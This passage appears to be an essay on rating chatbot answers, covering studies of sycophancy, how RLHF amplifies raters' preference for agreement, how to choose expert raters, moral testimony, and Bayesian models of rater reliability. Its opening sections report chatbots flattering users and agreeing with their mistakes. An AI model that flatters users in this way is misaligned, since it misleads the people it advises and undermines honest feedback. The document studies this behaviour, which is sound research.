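*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. So they may not have mistaken flattery for good advice, but a developer that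 recorded only their choices could make that mistake.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, this version ended with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the model without special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any of the others.

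Naveed and Fain's finding doesn't show that people prefer false answers, because they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and there is no agreed right answer about the four-day week. They also point out that people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement.

More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings, though. Neither of Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated neutral or affirming answers above critical ones, but their ratings fell again when the flattery became strong. So raters would mark down the most blatant flattery, but they could still miss mild flattery, like the subtle mistakes in the earlier example.

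### How a small bias grows in training

A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect once a developer trains on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In a simplified version of their result, all answers that agree with a user's mistake get one score and all answers that correct it get another. If the reward model fits the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, then:

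odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (odds that raters prefer agreement)^β

Here β measures how hard the developer pushes the system towards high scores. Suppose the system originally agrees with the user's mistake half the time, which is odds of 1, and raters prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. With β at 5, the system's odds of agreeing rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so it agrees with the mistake 88 per cent of the time. If raters instead prefer the correction 60 per cent of the time, the system agrees with the mistake only 12 per cent of the time.

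To find out which direction is more common, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Correction scored higher on the rest, but a system that reinforces a user's mistake a third of the time is still a poor adviser. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, giving it more answers to pick from increased agreement on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The experiment started from finished reward models, so it doesn't establish how much of the preference for agreement came from raters.

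Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with the user. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. The researchers expect shared mistakes to matter most when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a thumbs up on ChatGPT. If they are right, having someone else rate the answer would reduce sycophancy, but they haven't tested this. An independent rater can still share a common misconception, so it helps to find one who knows the subject.

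### How a developer can choose specialists

Suppose two pharmacists rate answers about medicines for a developer, and they disagree about whether a dose is safe. The manager who has to decide between them knows no pharmacology. Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem. He defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions, whether or not they have a reputation for expertise. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use.

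| Goldman's kind of evidence | What the developer could look at | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Each pharmacist's written reasons, and their replies to each other | The manager can't check the technical claims |
| Agreement from other experts | Which side other pharmacists take | They may all be repeating the same source |
| Assessments by other experts, including credentials | Licences, degrees and references | A good dispenser of medicines may be a careless reader of chatbot answers |
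| Interests and biases | What each pharmacist stands to gain | A whole profession can share a bias |
| Track record | How often each has been right before | Someone has to know which past judgments were right |

The manager can learn something from the pharmacists' debate even if she doesn't fully understand it. Goldman thinks that if one pharmacist answers every objection and the other never does, this is some evidence that the first knows more. But he warns against judging people by how quickly and smoothly they speak, because well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

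His warning also applies to raters. A rater who judges an answer on an unfamiliar subject is a novice listening to an apparent expert. Chatbots write fluently whether or not they are right, so fluency is a worse guide to a chatbot's knowledge than to a person's, especially if the developer has trained the chatbot on the choices of people who were impressed by fluency.

Goldman doesn't think a novice should just count how many experts agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. A second pharmacist's agreement with the first adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Goldman also considers experts' interests, citing a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues reviewed research on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored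 by non-profit organisations, but in only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A developer should similarly ask whether a specialist earns more by finishing quickly, or fears that the chatbot will take their job.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. A novice can use them even if she couldn't judge the answers when they were given, because some claims that only an expert can judge at first are easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. Likewise, a manager who can't read code can still see whether a program crashes when a specialist said it would.

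Such a record is much harder to build in the brother case, because even a counsellor with decades of experience may rarely learn what would have happened if the family had acted differently. It is also unclear whether anyone could have a track record on the moral part of the question.

A specialist's good record also goes out of date as the system changes. A pharmacist who caught nearly every error in last year's answers may miss the errors that remain after a year of training. The developer should keep testing specialists on current answers, particularly those that the reward model scores highly, because these are likely to contain the mistakes that raters tend to miss.

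### Specialists and crowd workers compared

Specialists cost more than crowd workers, so a developer needs to know how much better their judgments are. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared a specialist with crowd workers on hate speech in German TikTok material. The crowd rated the items first, and the specialist then rated 120 of them without seeing the crowd's verdicts. The specialist agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3 per cent of the items, and on 96.3 per cent of those where the crowd had been unanimous. For this job, a developer could have used the crowd for most items and kept the specialist for the disputed ones. But the study used only one specialist, and its result may not apply to tasks such as recognising a dangerous dose, which far fewer people can do than can recognise hate speech in their own language.

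Crowds did much worse in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which drew on tasks from 14 research papers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, crowd workers' agreement with the human coders averaged 0.199. Language models' agreement was higher, at 0.329, but still low. Whether a crowd can replace more careful judges evidently depends on the task.

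Specialists may not agree with each other either. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate emotional support from chatbots, which is closer to the brother case than hate speech is. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.80 for how well an answer soothed the user and 0.69 for how well it helped the user see things differently, but only 0.40 for a third measure, called Endorse. A developer that hired only one such expert could not tell from the ratings which ones another expert would dispute.

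## Whether a developer can take a rater's word on moral questions

Suppose the user in the brother case has promised to keep the loans quiet. A rater picks B and writes that telling the parents would be a betrayal. No later event will prove the rater right or wrong the way a crash proves a program faulty. Even if the brother stops borrowing once the parents know, breaking the promise may still have been wrong.

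### What a rater thinks is wrong, and what is wrong

The developer could draw two conclusions from this rating:

1. The rater thinks it would be wrong to tell the parents.
2. It would be wrong to tell the parents.

A developer can check what a rater thinks about promises within families as a pollster would, by asking again or rewording the question. Whether the rater is right is a moral question, and a developer that accepts the answer because the rater gave it is relying on moral testimony. The developer then needs a further reason to think that this rater tends to be right about such promises. Adding more raters doesn't provide that reason, because large numbers of people can be wrong together, as many once were about slavery.

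The two conclusions would be closer if morality depended on what people value. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert discuss this with McGrath, a Princeton philosopher. If right and wrong depended on a culture's moral code, as cultural relativists think, a good poll would come close to settling a moral question. But McGrath points out that people who argue about abortion don't act as if it were a matter of opinion. Most philosophers who deny that there is one true morality also try to explain how people can get moral questions wrong. If people can get these questions wrong, a developer has to consider how often its raters do.

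McGrath also distinguishes pure from impure moral deference, where deference means adopting someone else's view as your own. A student who believes a history lecturer about which Nazi was the worst is relying on what the lecturer knows about their crimes, so the deference is impure. Deference is pure if both people have the same facts and one adopts the other's moral view simply because the other is a better judge. Pure deference can look odd. Nobody is surprised if a man turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction, but if he sees nothing wrong with eating meat and still believes it is wrong because she says so, people wonder why he doesn't think about it himself.

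A developer that relies on a rater's knowledge of how brothers react is practicing impure deference. Relying on the rater's answer about the promise is closer to pure deference, because the rater and the designer have read the same few lines about the family.

### Whether a firm needs moral understanding

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) lists several possible problems with trusting other people about morality. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Trusting testimony might also damage the hearer's character, or the hearer may have good reason to seek moral understanding instead. Hills developed the last idea in a 2009 paper, which *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) quotes at length and then argues against.

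Hills's example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Eleanor may now have a true belief, but she lacks moral understanding, which for Hills includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to follow such explanations. The argument that this matters runs roughly as follows:

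1. An action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, the person has to understand them.
3. Hearing that an action is right doesn't by itself provide that understanding.
4. So a person who does the right thing only because someone said so deserves less credit for it.

Hills concludes that adults have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony. Sliwa replies that testimony can include the reason, as when a friend says that a remark was wrong because it was cruel. When it doesn't, she blames the ignorance of the person relying on the testimony, not the testimony itself. In one of her cases, Sam sees a child drowning, can't decide whether the child's life outweighs his expensive suit, and phones a friend, who tells him to jump in. Something is badly wrong with Sam, but phoning was the best thing he could have done. According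 to a blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), Hills is right that understanding is worth more than mere knowledge, but there is no reason to think that people do better by ignoring reliable testimony.

Hills's argument has little force against a firm, because a firm could choose the right behaviour without earning any moral credit for it. The user needs advice that doesn't wrong him, his brother or his parents, and it matters little to any of them whether a product manager deserves credit for that advice.

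A firm has a different reason to want to understand why one answer is better, which is that its reward model will apply the rating to families that no rater has considered. A designer who knows that B is better because of the promise can see that it may not be better where nobody promised anything, or where the brother is emptying the parents' savings account. The designer couldn't work out these exceptions just from knowing that raters picked B.

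So the developer should ask for reasons as well as verdicts. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give a hearer moral understanding if it is cooperative and not just something to defer to. The choice-blindness experiments showed that raters' explanations are poor evidence of what caused their clicks, but that matters less here. A rater who thinks of the promise only after clicking has still given the designers a reason they can judge for themselves.

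Sliwa also describes a woman who always asks her mother what to do and then blames her when things go wrong. She wants someone else to be responsible, so she isn't really asking for advice. A developer would be doing much the same if it collected ratings on contested questions mainly so it could say that the public had decided.

### Why moral reliability is hard to check

McGrath worries about how to identify people who are good at moral judgment. She told Pierson and Gibert that anyone can check a weather app's prediction of rain in the next half hour by going outside. But the philosophers Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard hold very different moral theories, and you have to use your own moral judgment to decide which of them is more often right. Pierson added that, while a person with no sense of direction can still find out who has a good one, a person with poor moral judgment will tend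 to pick advisers whose judgment is also poor.

A doctorate in ethics is evidence that a rater knows the moral arguments, but not that the rater reaches the right conclusions more often than other people. Singer has proposed that moral experts are people who reason well, understand moral concepts, know the main theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath objects that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that the professors who best meet these criteria still disagree with one another about all kinds of moral questions. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert can't be separated from moral theory.

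McGrath thinks moral deference can give people knowledge, and that morality differs from other subjects only in degree. Unrest may be a sign that a society is unjust, which gives some indirect evidence of who is right. People's past disagreements can also be evidence. If you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and I have usually come to agree with you after thinking it over, I have some reason to expect that you are right about the questions we still disagree about.

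A developer could collect such a record by noting where a rater and the designers disagree, showing each side the other's reasons without names a month later, and counting who changes their mind. If the designers adopted the rater's view in 20 of 40 cases and the rater adopted theirs in five, that would be some evidence that the rater notices things the designers miss. But the rater might just write more persuasively, so this would not be an independent check.

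Sliwa has three replies to the demand for an independent check. The most persuasive is that the demand applies equally to our own judgment. If designers can't check whether a rater is right about the promise, they can't check whether they themselves are right about it either, so they have no grounds for preferring their own view. This counts against a developer that overrules raters simply because it trusts its staff, but it could also be a reason to trust neither the raters nor the staff.

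She also points out that we can't assess someone's eyesight without using our own senses, or their mathematics without doing or trusting some mathematics, yet we rely on people in both areas. The comparison is weaker for contested moral questions, where mistakes are harder to detect. People who add the same column of figures separately usually get the same total, and someone who misjudges a distance may walk into a door.

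Her third reply is that a patient choosing a doctor needs only some reason to think the doctor is reliable about headaches, and doesn't have to test whether the doctor knows the cure for cancer. Likewise, we can have reasons to trust someone on a particular moral question, for instance because we have seen them judge similar cases well.

### When raters disagree about what is right

Sliwa accepts that testimony isn't a reliable guide to controversial questions, moral or otherwise. If distinguished experts disagree about whether your painting is a real Monet, you can't settle the question by believing one of them. The same applies to Eleanor, who could as easily have asked an equally sensible friend who thought eating meat was fine.

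The promise may be controversial in the same way. Say 70 per cent of careful raters think it would be wrong to tell the parents. A rater picked at random has a 70 per cent chance of being right if the majority is right, and a 30 per cent chance if the minority is. So even if the developer is certain that the majority is right, it can't be more than 70 per cent confident in an answer based on that rater's word alone. Asking more people would measure the split more precisely, but wouldn't show which side is right.

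When two sides disagree on a moral question, though, they aren't always equally likely to be right. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* argues, against McGrath, that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now reasonably think they are less likely to be mistaken than their opponents. McGrath herself mentions Jeremy Bentham on animals and John Stuart Mill on women as ahead of their time. She told Pierson and Gibert that such people are hard to recognise in advance, because the fact that many decent people do something looks like evidence that it isn't wrong. If a developer had compared Mill's ratings with those of his contemporaries, he would have seemed to be making repeated mistakes.

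*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation of why moral deference seems suspicious, which is that people usually defer to someone no better placed to judge than they are. This would be strange in any subject. A mathematician wouldn't normally accept a result just because an equally good colleague believed it. If that is the whole problem, a developer can rely on a rater's moral judgment when it has reason to think the rater is better placed to judge than its own designers.

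Sliwa describes two such reasons, and one is bias. In one example, Tom and Sara want to know whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents to pay more towards their wedding. They ask a friend because they will have to find the money themselves if the answer is no. A developer that earns more when users keep talking has a similar conflict of interest when deciding whether its chatbot should tell a lonely user to log off and call a friend. A rater who is paid the same for either answer doesn't share that interest.

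The other reason is skill. Some people can tell that an email is rude when others see nothing wrong with it, and Sliwa thinks people also vary in how well they notice unfairness. She compares this to reading X-rays, which takes practice. A developer would still need evidence that a particular rater had the skill, but not that the rater was a moral expert in general.

### Deferring to reduce the risk of wronging people

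David Enoch uses a similar comparison to defend deference. He argues in *Moral Deference* that people are morally required to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when all else is equal. Deferring to someone who is more likely to be right can therefore be admirable and sometimes obligatory.

Suppose the designers would handle 70 out of 100 cases like the lonely user's correctly, and the raters would handle 80 correctly. If the designers rely on their own judgment instead of the raters', they will get ten more cases wrong. A person might accept some extra risk in her own life to think for herself, but a firm can't reasonably make its users bear that risk. Enoch's argument is therefore at least as strong for a firm as for a person, and the firm can act on it without understanding why the raters are right.

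Nobody has those two figures, for the reasons McGrath gives, but the argument requires only a comparison. A developer can know that its own judgment is biased in a way that the raters' isn't, even without knowing how often raters are right about lonely users.

A developer can also act on a rater's warning without believing it. Say the developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that telling the parents would wrong the brother, and a 60 per cent chance that keeping quiet would wrong the parents. It also thinks that breaking the promise, if wrong, would be twice as bad. If keeping quiet counts as 1 when it is wrong, the expected wrongs are:

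telling the parents: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

speaking to the brother first: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Speaking to the brother first is then the safer advice, even though the developer thinks it is probably mistaken. It also leaves the user free to tell the parents later, while telling them now can't be undone. But the argument depends on the judgment that one wrong would be twice as bad as the other, and nobody can check that moral judgment independently.

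### What a reductionist could accept

A strict reductionist wants positive reasons to trust a rater that don't ultimately rest on testimony. The designers' own moral judgments meet that condition, since nobody had to tell them that blackmail is wrong. If they review 200 of a rater's past choices in such clear cases and agree with 195 of them, they have a decent reason to trust the rater in other clear cases, though these are the cases where they need the rater least.

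In contested cases, the same method mainly shows that the rater thinks as the designers do. That is enough for a rater in the extension role, whose job is to judge as the designers would, but it isn't much evidence that the rater is right. An answer key for moral questions has the same weakness, because its answers also come from someone's moral judgment. So a strict reductionist can rarely justify believing a contested moral claim on a rater's word. The main exceptions are cases where the designers know they are biased or have seen the rater notice what they miss.

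Moral testimony doesn't necessarily have to meet a higher standard than other testimony. *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony* (McShane, 2019) argues that the major theories of testimony, both reductionist and non-reductionist, support treating the two in the same way. Even if the standard is the same, evidence that meets it may be scarcer for moral questions. A non-reductionist would let the developer believe a rater about an uncontroversial moral question, but could hold that widespread disagreement among careful people defeats the justification for taking a rater's word. Philosophers haven't settled the wider dispute over moral testimony. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva, 2022) rejects four major accounts of what is wrong with moral testimony, including the one based on understanding, but defends a moderate pessimism on other grounds.

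The developer can still learn what people believe. If it asks a representative sample of adults in Brazil whether the user should break his promise, it gets ordinary survey evidence about moral opinion there. It may then decide to follow that opinion, perhaps because it has agreed to give the group some authority. It can truthfully say that its chatbot reflects what most of these people think is right, but the survey gives it no grounds for saying that the chatbot's advice is right.

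### When it is unjust to discount a rater

A developer that can't check raters' moral judgment may be tempted to judge their credibility by who they are. Miranda Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) describes how this can wrong a speaker. Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility because of prejudice. In the central case, the prejudice is about the speaker's social identity, such as race, class or gender.

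Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young Black man, is on trial for raping a white woman. Her injuries show that her attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely disbelieve him because their prejudice keeps them from seeing that he is telling the truth. People with good intentions can also dismiss someone's word out of prejudice. In *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Herbert Greenleaf puts Marge's correct suspicion of a murderer down to "female intuition", apparently to calm her down.

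Hearers can underrate someone without doing them an injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she has met, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives his views on ethics less weight than she would give a fellow ethicist's. He is an ethicist employed by a medical department. Her mistake is innocent, and even if she had searched carelessly, Fricker would call it foolish but not unjust. Hearers owe it to a speaker to match their trust to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth.

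It is prudent for a developer to ignore a rater who took four seconds to compare two long answers. It can also be prudent to leave out Kenyan raters when the developer wants to know what most Canadians think. But if the question is whether it is wrong to break a promise to a brother, it would be prejudice to give Kenyan raters less weight on the assumption that they are less thoughtful. The same fact about a rater can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another, so a developer can't tell whether discounting a rater is prudent until it has decided what its ratings are evidence of.

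People with direct experience of a harm are a harder case. Sliwa cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who ought to defer to his female roommates about what is sexist. Suppose a new employee shows a chatbot a message in which her manager tells her to smile more because clients like a pretty face, and asks whether to take it seriously. Nine raters prefer an answer that calls the message a clumsy compliment. The tenth, who has had such messages from a manager herself, prefers an answer that treats it as a possible first step towards harassment.

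The developer might discount the tenth rater on the grounds that she is too close to the subject. Without evidence that experience of such messages makes people worse judges, this would be prejudice, particularly if the developer assumed that people who have never received one are neutral. Sliwa thinks experience can make someone better at recognising sexism, but warns that there is "no easy route from background to competence". A woman may also see sexism where there is none.

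*Against Deference* (2010), a blog post critical of Fricker, distinguishes asking someone what she saw as a witness from asking her what she knows from studying the matter. The tenth rater may be able to say that the messages she received became more explicit over the following months. This is ordinary testimony about events, and the developer can compare it with research on harassment at work. Her view that the message is wrong is moral testimony. The developer can learn from her about the risk to the employee even if it doesn't defer to her about whether the message is wrong.

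The post also observes that deferring to one rater always means discounting others. If the tenth rater's choice counts for more, the other nine are also owed a reason why theirs count for less. The tenth rater's experience with such messages is a good reason in this case, but it wouldn't justify giving her extra weight on tax advice.

Anonymity makes it harder to act on some of this prejudice, because a developer that knows raters only by number can't react to their names or accents. But the developer also can't see that the tenth rater has relevant experience. If it automatically removed raters who often disagreed with the majority, it might remove her without anyone having considered her case. On Fricker's account, this could begin as an innocent error. It would be harder to excuse if the developer found out whom it was removing and kept doing it.

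### Whether a varied pool of raters is more accurate

Recruiting more widely is one way to avoid missing people like the tenth rater. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, warn of the "tyranny of the crowd worker", in which a model mainly reflects the preferences of the few people who rated its answers or wrote the guidelines. In their example, one group might consider the sentence "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" hate speech, while another might consider it a legitimate expression of frustration. A developer that recruited from only one of these groups might not discover the disagreement.

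González Barman, Lohse and de Regt go further and argue that variety can make the results more accurate as well as fairer. They draw on philosophers of science who think that people in different social positions notice different things. For example, primatologists used to explain social hierarchies mainly by what male animals did, and the active role of females became apparent only when more women entered the field. They also argue that social scientists and retirement home managers helped expose problematic assumptions in modelling of the coronavirus pandemic.

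They consider the objection that varied perspectives may correct factual errors, but varied moral values will make the result less objective. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, they reply that values can't be kept out, because someone always has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. In their view, a process can still be objective if it is balanced between different values, or if its results come from open discussion in a diverse group.

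This is a good argument for using a varied group to find considerations that a narrow one would overlook. It is a weaker argument that a varied group will be more accurate on moral questions. The primatologists could check who was right by watching the animals again, but there is no similar way to find out who is right about the sentence on immigrants. The one technical result that González Barman and colleagues cite, by Yamagata and colleagues in 2021, concerns trainers who differed in skill and reliability, not in moral views.

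Raters also usually choose alone, without open discussion, and the developer combines their choices. For the manager's message, if nine raters chose "clumsy compliment" and one disagreed, the Bradley-Terry formula would put "clumsy compliment" about 2.2 points ahead. The developer would have recruited someone who saw the danger and then trained its chatbot to play the danger down. It would do better to show that rater's reasons to the other nine and ask them to choose again.

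## How much weight to give a rater nobody knows

A developer that recruits more widely will take on more raters it knows nothing about. Suppose the designers in the brother case ask a new rater whether a private talk is more likely to stop the borrowing than telling the parents. The designers strongly doubt it, but the rater says yes. The designers could conclude that they were wrong about how brothers behave, or that the rater is a poor judge of how brothers behave.

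When a rater nobody knows makes a judgment that seems wrong, the developer should move slightly toward that judgment and also trust the rater less. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of someone telling you that the Earth is flat. You should then think a flat Earth slightly more likely, but also trust the speaker less.

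People seem to reason like this without being told to. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave people claims, for example that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Some read that the claim came from a clinical nurse specialist, others that it came from a drug addict. The source affected how much people believed a claim, and an unexpected claim lowered their trust in the source. Designers who read a new rater's choices will probably react the same way.

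### A rater who is either perfect or guessing

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, worked out how far each belief should move. They were writing about scientific instruments, but their model also fits people. It assumes that a source either always reports the truth or answers at random, and that the hearer doesn't know which. A developer needs three numbers to use it:

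- h is the probability it gives the claim before the rater answers.
- r is the probability that the rater is reliable.
- a is the probability that a rater who answers at random says yes.

A reliable rater says yes only if the claim is true, so the chance of getting a yes in this way is h × r. A guessing rater says yes with probability a whether or not the claim is true, which adds (1 − r) × a. Together:

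P(yes) = hr + (1 − r)a

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives both new beliefs. The developer takes the chance of a yes that comes with a true claim, or from a reliable rater, and divides it by the chance of any yes:

P(claim is true, given a yes) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

P(rater is reliable, given a yes) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Say r is 0.6 and a is 0.5. The table shows how many yeses the developer would get in 1,000 such cases, depending on how likely it thought the claim was to be true.

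| | Claim starts at 0.5 | Claim starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yeses from reliable raters (claim true) | 300 | 60 |
| Yeses from guessing raters, claim true | 100 | 20 |
| Yeses from guessing raters, claim false | 100 | 180 |
| All yeses | 500 | 260 |
| Share of yeses where the claim is true | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Share of yeses from reliable raters | 0.60 | 0.23 |

If the designers had no opinion about brothers, the rater's "yes" raises the probability they assign to the claim from 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves their trust in the rater at 0.6. If they had started at only 0.1, the same answer raises the probability to about 0.31 and lowers their trust to about 0.23. The difference comes entirely from what the designers expected.

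The second formula has a simpler form in odds:

odds that the rater is reliable after a yes = odds before × h / a

Trust therefore rises if the claim was more likely than a random yes, and falls if it was less likely. The value of a depends partly on the screen layout. If B always appears on the right and careless raters click the right-hand option 90% of the time, then a is 0.9 for a choice of B. With h at 0.5 and r at 0.6, a click on B raises B's chance of being better only to 0.73, while a click on A would raise A's chance to 0.94. Shuffling the positions brings a back to 0.5.

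The model also assumes that the rater's reliability has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. That assumption would fail if the designers asked whether most people misjudge how brothers react, because if most people do, that is a reason to doubt the rater too.

Raters sometimes report a sign of a problem instead of the problem itself, for instance that an answer gives no source for its dose. Suppose three-quarters of wrong answers and a quarter of right ones give no source, and h, r and a are all 0.5. In Bovens and Hartmann's full model, this report raises the probability that the answer is wrong to 0.625. A direct report that the answer is wrong would raise it to 0.75.

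No real rater is always right or always guessing. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain that the model can still represent a partly reliable source, because r expresses the hearer's uncertainty. With r at 0.6 and a at 0.5, the developer expects the rater to be right 80 per cent of the time. But the model handles slips badly. If a rater answers the same question yes, then no, then yes, the model implies that they are certainly guessing, so a developer who relied on it would dismiss many people who have a real preference.

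### Why surprising ratings count for least

Suppose two new raters, Ana and Ben, both start with a trust of 0.6, and each says yes to three unrelated claims. The designers had thought each of Ana's claims 90 per cent likely and each of Ben's 10 per cent likely. By the odds formula, their trust in Ana rises to 0.90 and in Ben falls to 0.01. Each rater then says yes to a further claim that the designers think 10 per cent likely. Ana's yes raises their estimate to 67 per cent, while Ben's leaves it at about 10 per cent.

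This is reasonable if the designers' expectations are accurate. Claims correctly given a probability of 10 per cent are usually false, so someone who keeps endorsing them is probably guessing. But if none of the designers has lived in a family like the user's, Ben may be the only person on the project who knows how such brothers behave. The designers would then have rewarded Ana for telling them three things they already knew and ignored three things they could have learned from Ben.

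A developer that grades raters by how well they match its own expectations therefore discounts the reports it could learn the most from. This does little harm in the extension role, but it defeats the purpose of the evidence role.

It is better to use surprise to choose which answers to check. In the table, about 31 of every 100 yeses to an unlikely claim are correct, so if the designers could check 100 of them, they would find about 31 cases in which they had been wrong. Checking 100 yeses to claims they already thought 90 per cent likely would mostly confirm what they believed.

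### Raters who are reliably wrong

Bovens and Hartmann's worst rater guesses, but a rater can do worse than that. The contractor who chose the worst answer on purpose was wrong much more often than a coin would have been. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, presented a model that allows for such people. The hearer considers every possible level of reliability, from always wrong to always right, and gives each a probability. If M is the average of these levels, weighted by their probabilities, then:

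P(claim is true, given a yes) = hM / (hM + (1 − h)(1 − M))

A yes supports the claim if M is above a half, counts against it if M is below a half, and makes no difference if M is exactly a half. In one of Olsson's simulations, Sherlock Holmes's trust in his brother Mycroft is only 0.189, so when Mycroft tells him a claim is false, Holmes's belief in it rises from 52 to 82 per cent.

The hearer also updates M, giving more probability to the levels of reliability that would have predicted the report well and less to those that would have predicted it badly. Suppose the developer starts with M at two-thirds, with probability spread over all levels but weighted towards the reliable end. A new rater says yes to a claim that the developer thinks 10 per cent likely, and M falls to 0.55. If the rater then says yes to an unrelated claim that the developer thinks equally unlikely, M falls to 0.45.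 The developer would now treat the rater's yes as a weak reason to believe the opposite, even though the rater may be well informed.

Believing the opposite of what a liar says can lead a hearer to the truth if the hearer has other evidence. In Olsson's simulations, communities of liars still moved towards the truth on average, though only about a third as far as honest ones. The agents could also consult their own sources, which helped them work out whom to disbelieve. A developer that knew a contractor always picked the worse answer could reverse the ratings and learn a good deal from them.

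When hearers rely on their expectations, though, people who start out on opposite sides can move further apart. Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, argues that this happens even to agents who follow the rules of probability, provided they allow that a source may be systematically wrong. Two design teams with opposite views about the brother case could read the same ratings and end up trusting different raters. In their paper on changing trust, Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn found something similar in simulated networks of 50 agents. Agents who updated their trust got closer to the truth at first. But when sources were right only 66 per cent of the time, agents who kept their trust fixed later did better, because some updaters had settled on the wrong answer and could take contrary reports as support for it.

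### Whether trust can start from nothing

Merdes and colleagues tested how well both models work when the hearer has little information. A simulated agent with no opinion about a claim received ten reports on it from one source. The agent started with a trust in the source of about two-thirds. After each report, it revised both that trust and its belief about the claim, which required modifying Bovens and Hartmann's model. The researchers varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. For comparison, they included an agent that never changed its trust.

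The two models that updated their trust in the source ended up about as accurate as the agent that kept its trust fixed, and none of the three did well when the source was usually wrong. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell ten false reports in a row from ten true ones. An agent that mildly trusts the source believes the early reports, then counts the later ones in the source's favour because they agree with what it now believes.

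The researchers then told the agents how often claims of this kind were true. Agents using Olsson's model got better at recognising liars, but they still made large errors in many settings. When nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false, the agents relied so heavily on that frequency that they practically ignored the reports. If the source was also very reliable, Olsson's agent did worse than the one that never changed its trust.

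Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can accurately estimate a source's reliability from scratch. Without a record of how often relevant past reports were right, the estimate depends too much on the hearer's initial trust.

A developer differs from these agents because it usually asks a rater about many things instead of asking about one thing ten times. But if the designers have no opinion on the questions, the answers won't change their trust in the rater, however many there are. When the designers give a claim a probability of 0.5, and a is also 0.5, the odds formula multiplies their trust by one. Olsson's model gives the same result for a claim at 0.5.

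### Where a starting value can come from

von Sydow and colleagues distinguish between judging a source by one's own beliefs and judging it by outcomes. A manufacturer can find out how reliable a pregnancy test is by waiting to see who has a baby. They admit that this needs some trust too, since what anyone observes is a belly or a baby and not the pregnancy itself. But the outcome is far more certain than the test, which is enough for practical purposes.

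A new rater has no track record yet, but similar raters may have one. Suppose the last 200 recruits from the same data company did the same job, and 80 per cent of their answers to two-way questions later proved right. With a at 0.5, the newcomer's starting r would be 0.6. The earlier recruits' record is a reason to trust the newcomer to some extent without relying on the newcomer's word or the company's.

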